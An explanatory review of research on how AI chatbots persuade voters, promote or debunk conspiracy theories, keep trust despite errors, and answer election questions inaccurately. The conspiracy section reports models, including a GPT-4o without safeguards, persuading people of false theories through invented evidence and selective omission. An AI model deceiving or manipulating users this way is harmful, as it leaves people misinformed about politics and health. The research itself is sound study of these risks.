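The companion study tested opinions of candidates, which are usually harder to change than opinions on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference from 0 (full support for one leading candidate) to 100 (full support for the other), then talked with a model that argued for one of the two. The researchers instructed the models to be respectful and rely on facts, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

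The table shows how far apart the two groups ended up when their models supported different candidates. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some models to argue without facts or evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap with ordinary instructions (points) | Gap without facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Trump and Harris | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada, Poilievre and Carney | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
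| Poland, Nawrocki and Trzaskowski | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

When the models were told not to use facts, they lost more than half of their effect in Canada and more than three quarters in Poland. Because the researchers assigned this ban at random, the result is better causal evidence than the link between claims and persuasion across the British strategies. Two other restrictions in Poland, which made the model's arguments less personal or less specific, did not significantly reduce its effect. But the ban on facts removed both true and false claims, so these results don't show whether the accuracy of those claims affects persuasion.

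The effects were much larger when people had less settled opinions. Lin and colleagues also asked 501 people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 without extreme views, those who talked with a model that argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with one that argued against it. Even strong opponents became 14.8 points more supportive than similar people in a control group, while strong supporters who heard the case against moved by 5.6 points. Human campaigns also have more success with ballot measures than with presidential candidates.

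In all three countries, models arguing for the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". The difference could also come from the arguments circulating in favour of particular candidates, and the experiments cannot separate these explanations.

The less accurate side was not clearly more persuasive. In the United States, talking with the pro-Harris model raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and talking with the pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.4. In Canada, the pro-Carney model raised Carney's share by 5.0 points. The pro-Poilievre model raised Poilievre's by 7.2 with ordinary instructions and 2.5 without facts, an average of about 4.8. The candidates and their potential supporters differ in too many ways for these comparisons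 to isolate the effect of accuracy, but there is no sign in them that errors made the models more persuasive.

Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 towards Harris. It seems to have swapped the two figures, because the paper's regressions show a wider gap between the models' effects among Trump supporters, who had more room to move towards Harris.

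### Are these shifts large?

In heise's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*, Christian Hoffmann, who studies political communication at the University of Leipzig, called the shifts comparatively small. He argued that people readily update what they know about a controversial subject but not necessarily their attitude to it, so he would not conclude that participants had really changed their minds. Felix Simon of the University of Oxford pointed out in the same article that a changed preference does not automatically lead to a different vote.

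*Nature* also published the referees' comments on the manuscript, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale would matter in a national election full of competing messages. The referee also noted that people who agree to spend several minutes talking with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than other voters.

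By a rough calculation, a six-minute conversation about Trump or Harris moved the average American only slightly further than one political advertisement, although Lin and colleagues, and later Vargiu and Nai, describe the effect as larger than that of typical political advertising. The 2.9 points are the difference between people who heard opposite cases, so each model accounts for roughly half of that, or 1.5 points. In the 59 advertising experiments by Coppock and colleagues, an advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, which has four steps, so the equivalent is about 1.2 points out of 100. The two scales measure somewhat different things. The conversations had a larger effect on people who opposed the model's candidate, and the Canadian and Polish results, at about 5 points per model, are also well above the advertising figure.

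The effects on voting intentions are easier to interpret. People who talked with the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked with the pro-Trump model. In Canada, the corresponding difference for Carney was 8.4 points. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist who wrote a commentary on the two studies, told Science News that the American conversations mostly changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate, not how they felt about their own candidate. That is consistent with the American result, in which about 97 in 100 people would vote as they would have anyway. A 3-point difference could still decide a close election if enough voters had such conversations, but it is far from certain that enough would.

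Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, thinks the experiments may understate AI's influence. He argued in the Science Media Centre Spain article that the experiments measure the effect of one short exchange, while people use AI every day in search engines and office software. He added that participants knew they were talking with an AI, and that people might trust the same text more in a familiar product. But a model in everyday software usually isn't told to argue for a candidate, so repeated use would not necessarily add to these effects.

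### From opinions to petitions

Nearly all this research measures what people say in a survey. To measure what they do, the British team ran two further experiments with newer models and 14,779 people (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*). The team asked participants to sign real petitions from groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Electoral Reform Society and Compassion in World Farming. Some participants talked with a model that tried to persuade them to sign, and a control group talked with one about a neutral subject such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address and submitted the form.

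The persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. Participants also gave more to the organisation behind the petition, though the sums were small. In the first experiment, they donated an average of 8 pence more from bonuses of between 50 pence and £4. When they could move other money they had raised to a different charity, they were 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organisation. They also put more effort into a dull clicking task to raise money, but this result depended largely on one petition about child poverty.

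The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effects on support for the petition and on signing it correlated at 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and at 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero. But with so few points to compare, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

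The results for information are more convincing because both experiments showed the same contrast. In the first, a model that gave facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models following other persuasive instructions, but it did no better at getting people to sign. In the second, the same strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. Opinions changed more in conditions where participants said they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but this reported learning did not predict how many signed.

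Facts had no advantage over other approaches, but they did not discourage signing, since every strategy raised it by at least 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly firm commitments raised it by 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies produced the largest increase, 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the conversations changed some people's opinions and prompted others to act on opinions they already held. The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not already supported the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who had. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons does not need many more facts about them, but may need a reason to sign now. The errors that come with making many claims would then help less, since making many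 claims did not produce extra signatures. However, the experiments did not vary accuracy, and signing a petition takes far less effort than voting.

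## Do people resist a false case or an unreliable assistant?

In experiments, people resist falsehoods mainly when they are already confident of the right answer, or when someone shows them that the source has been wrong. They also resist accurate sources that they believe are biased against them. Distrust can protect people only if they know or suspect that a source is unreliable. True positions usually have better evidence behind them, which might make people harder to mislead, but a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

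### One article, two authors

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale short articles on four current topics, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article named either a trusted or a distrusted source, with the same text in both cases. The sources for the submarine article were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

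Students were less willing to accept an article's conclusion when it came from a distrusted source. The share who moved towards the conclusion, minus the share who moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. But the students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly.

The main analysis covers only the 61 students who attended all three sessions, and the results varied by topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist persuaded slightly more students than *Fortune* magazine did. Every version named a source, so the experiment can't show whether trusted names helped or distrusted names hurt. Later research supports the general finding. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which a credible source increased attitude change by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations,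 measured straight after the message. That is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 65th.

When Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again four weeks later, the trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Their net gain had fallen by 10.7 points to about 12%, while the net gain for distrusted sources had risen by 7.4 points to about 14%.

### Why distrust can wear off

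Psychologists call a delayed rise in persuasion like this a "sleeper effect". The name comes from research on American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that an army film had changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this happens because people stop thinking of the source when the subject comes up, not because they forget who it was. More than half of the Yale students could still name the sources after four weeks.

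The sleeper effect is fragile, and some reviewers in the 1970s advised colleagues to stop looking for it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available experiments and found that the effect requires a strong argument and is larger when people learn, after hearing the message, that its source is unreliable. A typical experiment had only 27 people in the groups that received such a warning, too few to detect a small effect.

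Modern warnings about false news can also wear off. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, showed Americans 15 news headlines, mostly about politics, and told them which three were invented. The warning came before, alongside or after the headline. The warnings worked at first, but two weeks later the 418 people who completed both surveys tended to believe the false headlines again, especially those that suited their politics. Warning people beforehand helped slightly but did not prevent this.

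People who distrust an AI assistant usually do so before reading its answer, which should make a sleeper effect less likely. The effect is more likely when someone reads an answer and only later learns that it was wrong.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Thomas Costello and colleagues had already shown that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could increase that belief just as easily, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check judged 91% of the theories false.

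The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. Conversations lasted about five minutes. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the truth had no clear advantage on average.

Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued for the truth. When it argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward the model's position, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. But people also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking with it.

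The table shows the average change in belief. A false claim is one that scored below 40 out of 100 in an automated check.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
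| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. With or without them, the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

### What an instruction to be accurate changes

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model then raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it about as well as before.

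The instruction reduced the model's persuasive effect in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory once it began presenting facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model kept about 64% of its usual effect. By a rough calculation from these figures, slightly more than half of the overall reduction in effect came from weaker persuasion and the rest from the conversations in which the model did not promote the theory.

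Participants were not randomly assigned between experiments. Those in the third experiment were on average 11 years younger than those in the second, and the researchers label the third experiment's results exploratory. But the model's arguments against the theories worked about equally well in each of the first three experiments, so it is unlikely that the third group was simply harder to persuade.

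The model made false theories more believable even under the instruction. Costello and colleagues think it did so largely by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a form of selective coverage within a single conversation. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to object to.

These results seem to conflict with the British experiments, in which telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive on policy issues. A plausible explanation is that invented evidence matters most where true evidence is scarce. A model arguing for building more houses can find plenty of real figures, so made-up ones add little, whereas one arguing that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour has hardly any real evidence to use. This would also explain why the accuracy instruction did not weaken the case against the theories.

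The explanation is uncertain because the British instruction barely changed accuracy, while the American one cut the share of false claims from 23% to 6%. Some of the conspiracy results also fit the explanation poorly. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not much less than the average. Those conversations may have concerned theories with more real evidence behind them, or the instruction may have weakened the model in other ways, such as by making it more cautious. In the fourth experiment, Claude made a much smaller share of false claims than Grok or Gemini but raised belief at least as much, so models that make more false claims are not reliably more persuasive.

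### A model that changed sides

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently from the others. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. Only 3.6% of the model's claims were false.

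A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, even without an instruction to be accurate, but the other three models in the experiment show that developers did not always do so. All the models tested are older than the ones people use now, so the results don't show how today's assistants would respond.

### Corrections, and what people would share

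After each conversation in which a model argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues told the participant that the AI might have used false information. A second model then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, the warning and rebuttal lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting point. Belief also ended below its starting point with the ordinary GPT-4o.

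These corrections were unusually thorough. The second model could read the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead. People who get a wrong answer from an assistant at home rarely receive such a detailed correction. Participants also gave their final rating immediately afterwards, and the headline experiment by Grady and colleagues suggests that some of the false belief could return within weeks.

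In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After the models argued against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Arguments in favour had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would post in support by about 9 points, just short of statistical significance, and Gemini produced no clear change.

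This is the strongest truth advantage in the study. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, a false belief picked up from an AI would spread less easily than a correction. But nobody posted anything, and people may be less careful on a real platform.

### Do people learn that an assistant is unreliable?

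Nearly all persuasion experiments introduce people to a model they have never used. People who use the same assistant every day could learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments using questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size would have the smoother surface.

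Participants answered 30 such questions, each with two options, and then discussed five of them with a model. The model's advice on the first four gave it a track record, which could be entirely correct or entirely wrong. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the participant.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. A comparison group received only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table shows how many students in each group gave up their correct answer.

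| Type of advice | Earlier advice all right | Earlier advice all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to discount an assistant that kept getting things wrong. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded 48% of students, and the difference from the accurate assistant was not statistically significant. The 67% figure also shows a drawback of a good reputation, because these students followed a previously accurate assistant into an error. Feedback helped students judge the assistant's general reliability but not recognise that this particular answer was false.

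Students were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question on which each student had little confidence, and the assistant's answer was right about half the time. Without feedback, 89% adopted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four, compared with 90% for one that had always been right. With feedback, the figures were 61% and 95%. The students shown feedback on the assistant that was always wrong had rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet most of them still adopted its answer.

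People noticed some errors without feedback too. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, students who disagreed with the model switched to 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. They were still just as willing to follow the unreliable assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was generally unreliable.

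### A weak truth advantage

Jones and colleagues tested whether models argue better for the truth by combining the conversations in which the model's record could not distort the comparison. When people disagreed with the model, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong.

Almost all of this advantage came from people who were confident. The estimated advantage of being right was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer, and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confidence made people harder to persuade when they were right, but made less difference when they were wrong. The advantage did not appear with one-line hints, so it seems to depend on hearing the argument and finding it weak.

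This protection is limited because people usually ask an assistant about things they don't know. People's confidence is also a poor guide to what they know. Participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

Some of the truth advantage may come from the model rather than its audience. GPT-4.5, the model used in the first three experiments, sometimes gave up when it had to defend a false answer. Without the few conversations where this happened, the overall advantage was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant. Models may also argue better for answers they would have given anyway, which for these questions were usually the true ones.

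### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 386 adults took part online. Some received advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time.

When people disagreed with their adviser on the first question, GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 50%. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if its earlier advice had all been right, but 55% if half of it had been wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors.

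The human advisers were not experts, and the researchers often had them argue against their own original answers. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5, so they could be right and still sound unconvincing. They succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth but only 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 was better at arguing for a falsehood, succeeding 63% of the time, and the gap between that and its 78% success rate for the truth fell just short of statistical significance.

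### How often does politics provide feedback?

Some political questions provide quick feedback. If an assistant gives a voter the wrong closing time for her polling station, she may find the door locked. If it gives her the wrong unemployment rate, she can look up the official figure, though she probably won't. But if it tells her that a tax cut will raise wages, she may have to wait years to see whether it does. By then, many other things will have affected wages, and the parties will disagree about what the tax cut did. If the assistant leaves out a strong argument against the tax cut, she may never find out.

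Jones and colleagues make a similar point about feedback that arrives late, has several possible causes or never comes. Their experiments gave people an immediate, authoritative verdict, which is rare in politics. Merseyside's readers were an exception because they could check *The Sun*'s Hillsborough story with their neighbours.

Political users may differ from these participants in other ways. Nobody in the experiments was paid for correct answers or had a strong personal attachment to the answer to a probability puzzle. People may resist more when an assistant contradicts their politics, but they may also accept an error more readily when it fits their views. An assistant that is always wrong is also much easier to identify than one that is occasionally wrong.

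Some evidence suggests that everyday experience with AI teaches people some caution. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Party, age and religion made no clear difference. These are correlations, so frequent users may be harder to persuade for reasons other than what they have learned from using AI.

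Knowing that assistants make mistakes doesn't necessarily stop people from relying on them. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people who use AI to find news. They knew the answers were imperfect, but all preferred AI to visiting a publisher's site, mostly because it was convenient. Some trusted an answer because it cited an outlet they trusted, such as CNN, often without opening the links. This is a poor substitute for finding out whether the answer was right, since chatbots sometimes invent links or attribute quotations to the wrong source. The sample is too small to show how common this habit is.

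### When people think an accurate source is biased

People who can't check an assistant's accuracy may judge it by which side they think it favors. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how this judgment affects persuasion among 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens.

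Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a version of ChatGPT that argued for the economists' view, under instructions to be persuasive but not to fabricate evidence. Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen, another read a general notice that AI systems can be biased, and a third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth group read the third group's warning along with facts that tied OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leading politicians.

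| What people saw first | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | – |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 | 23% (9 to 35%) |
| Warning about training data and Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40%) |

The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken belief, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice had no detectable effect. Telling people that an AI may be biased apparently has little effect unless they think it is biased against their own side.

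The warnings changed how people saw the source. They did not change the model's instructions or the position it argued for, and they gave no evidence that economists were wrong about rent control or taxes. Perceived bias can therefore reduce the influence of an accurate source, at least if accuracy is judged by the consensus among economists. Some of the six beliefs, such as that the government should balance its budget as a household does, are partly matters of judgement.

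The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief was one that the participant's own party favoured. A Bayesian listener might reasonably trust a biased source less, but she would also ask whether the bias mattered for the particular question, which participants do not seem to have done. Those who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. This fits theories in which people defend their side against a hostile source.

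Even so, the model kept more than 70% of its effect after the stronger warning. The experiment measured opinions only once, right after a short conversation, so it can't show whether the warning would wear off or whether repeated accusations would reduce the effect further. American politicians in both parties already question the neutrality of AI systems, and Donald Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI". In the group that saw a blank screen, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

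The facts about Altman in the stronger warning were true, but each party's supporters saw a different selection. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and had once compared Trump to Hitler. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party's economic ideas.

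## How often are assistants wrong about politics, and do users end up misinformed?

AI assistants make factual mistakes about politics even when nobody has told them to persuade. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the share of answers with a factual error ranged from zero to more than a third, depending on the questions and the scoring. These errors don't necessarily leave users misinformed. In the main experiment on this question, people who researched political issues with an assistant learned about as much as people who used a search engine.

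### Questions about voting

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested the free versions of six assistants in June 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) wrote 20 questions for each of ten American states. Fifteen were ordinary questions about how to vote, and five were leading questions about disputed claims, such as voting by noncitizens. They asked each assistant every question in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 prompts, and checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources.

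Of the ordinary answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. De la Fuente and colleagues say 12% of answers could have misled voters enough to affect their ability to vote. That figure may be too low, because their scoring guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could also lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

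OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The models from xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%. The researchers asked each question only once per language, so small differences between models mean little.

Many of the errors involved rules that had recently changed. Every model except Gemini gave Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a mail ballot as five business days, but for 2026 it is five calendar days. Models also left out facts that they could supply when asked directly. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. The signature check appeared in 10 of 12 answers when the question was about this rule, but in only 4 of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail.

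The assistants handled the leading questions much better. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and affirmed it in 1%. Fact-checkers had already covered many of these claims at length, so the assistants may do worse with new or local rumours.

ISD picked its states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, which made the test harder than average. States United, an American election group, asked simpler questions, such as when a state holds its general election. Its *AI and Elections* (2026) reports errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but in none of 402 responses in early 2026.

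The second round used different questions and fewer states, which makes the improvement less clear. Google also stopped writing summaries for many election questions in February and showed only links, so at least 79 of the 402 responses made no factual claims that could be wrong. Other answers were accurate but incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time.

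In October 2026, shortly before the midterms, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven AI tools and found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's report.

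The *Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did find were wrong. Voters who get no district know they still have to look it up, though the article's subheading calls 48% an error rate. On these figures, about 11% of attempts produced a wrong district and 41% produced the right one.

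### Questions about the news

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, gave about 3,100 prompts on politics, the economy, health care and other subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of the 12,542 responses. ChatGPT made errors in 9% of its responses, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. Typical errors were wrong dates, figures and attributions. Claude, for instance, attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to a congressman who had died months earlier.

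Forum AI found that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed, but that total includes answers with a partisan lean and answers that cited a foreign state-controlled news outlet. Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), so more than half of all election answers were counted as flawed only because of their slant or sources.

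AI models did the grading. Forum AI adjusted them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. Their 14% disagreement rate is still higher than the error rate they found for ChatGPT. The large gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked them 30 news questions in 14 languages. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found significant problems in 45%. The most common were sourcing problems, in 31% of answers, which included missing sources and sources that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%.

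The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own journalism where possible, then judged how well they did so. This is a reasonable test of how assistants treat publishers, but it probably produces more sourcing problems than ordinary questions would. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24%, so one product accounts for much of the total. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier test to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026, a year after the broadcasters collected the answers.

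NewsGuard, which rates news sites, runs a narrower test. It catalogues false claims spreading online, writes prompts about them and counts how often chatbots repeat the claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that this rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts that the chatbots didn't answer fell from 31% to zero, according to a NewsGuard passage quoted by Popular Information. If all the remaining answers corrected the claim, corrections rose from 51% to 65%, and both false and correct answers increased because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer.

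NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% in January 2026. The January and May 2026 rounds each covered eleven chatbots but only ten false claims, so a few unusually easy or difficult claims could change the rate considerably.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

| Test | Questions | Answers with factual errors | Answers with any failure counted |
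|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues (ISD) | Voting rules, in English | 12% | 29% |
| States United, early 2026 | Basic voting information | 0% | No combined figure |
| Dewey Square Group, via Bot Mutiny | Voting logistics | 13.9% | No combined figure |
| Forum AI | Elections | 36% | 90% |
| EBU and BBC | News | 20% (significant problems) | 45% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | False claims in circulation | Over 28% | No combined figure |

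The two highest figures in the last column depend heavily on how the researchers judged slant or sources. An entirely true answer that cites a broken link would fail the broadcasters' test but not NewsGuard's.

Error rates depend just as much on the choice of questions. NewsGuard's prompts all concern falsehoods, which are a small part of what people ask about. Its rate measures how often chatbots repeat a false claim when someone brings it up, not how often they are wrong about politics in general. Tests with easy questions, such as the date of a general election, can understate that broader error rate.

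If one error is enough to make an answer count as wrong, longer answers will be wrong more often. Suppose 98% of an assistant's claims are true and its errors are independent. An answer with one claim then has a 2% chance of containing an error, but an answer with 20 claims has a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This may be why assistants score so much better on multiple-choice questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the same day's news, and many scored above 90%.

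None of these rates measures harm. An outdated registration deadline can keep someone from voting, while a stock price off by a few dollars will rarely change anyone's politics. A false claim about what a policy does may be harmless in one conversation but matter if millions of people hear it.

Auditors mostly ask one question at a time from accounts with no history, whereas real users ask follow-up questions and their assistants may remember earlier chats. MIT researchers are studying how much the answers depend on who is asking, but said it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

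### What assistants do to political knowledge

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, directly tested what readers believe after using chatbots, which an audit can't show. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used them to look up political information relevant to their vote, which corresponds to 13% of all eligible voters. When respondents listed their sources of political information for the previous four weeks, only 9% included chatbots, so the estimate depends on how the question is asked. Among people who had used chatbots for politics, 87% thought the answers were accurate.

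The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and then rated all the statements again. Some used an ordinary assistant (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and others used a search engine. The two topics each person did not research served as a comparison, to estimate how much their answers would have changed anyway.

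Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less. It widened the gap in belief between the two by 0.26 units in the statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32), or roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. The difference between assistants and search was only 0.02 units (interval −0.09 to 0.13). All three families of AI models gave similar results, and people who used an assistant finished in 18 minutes on average rather than 20.

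That interval allows for a modest difference in either direction. People could learn about a third less from an assistant than from a search engine, or about 50% more. Luettgau and colleagues write that the interval encloses the range of differences they had defined in advance as negligible. It would have to fit inside that range to show that the two methods are equivalent. The trial is therefore good evidence that people learn from assistants, but weaker evidence that they learn exactly as much as they do from search.

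Doing research also made people agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by similar amounts with either tool. It had no clear effect on their trust in institutions or on how often they switched sides on an issue.

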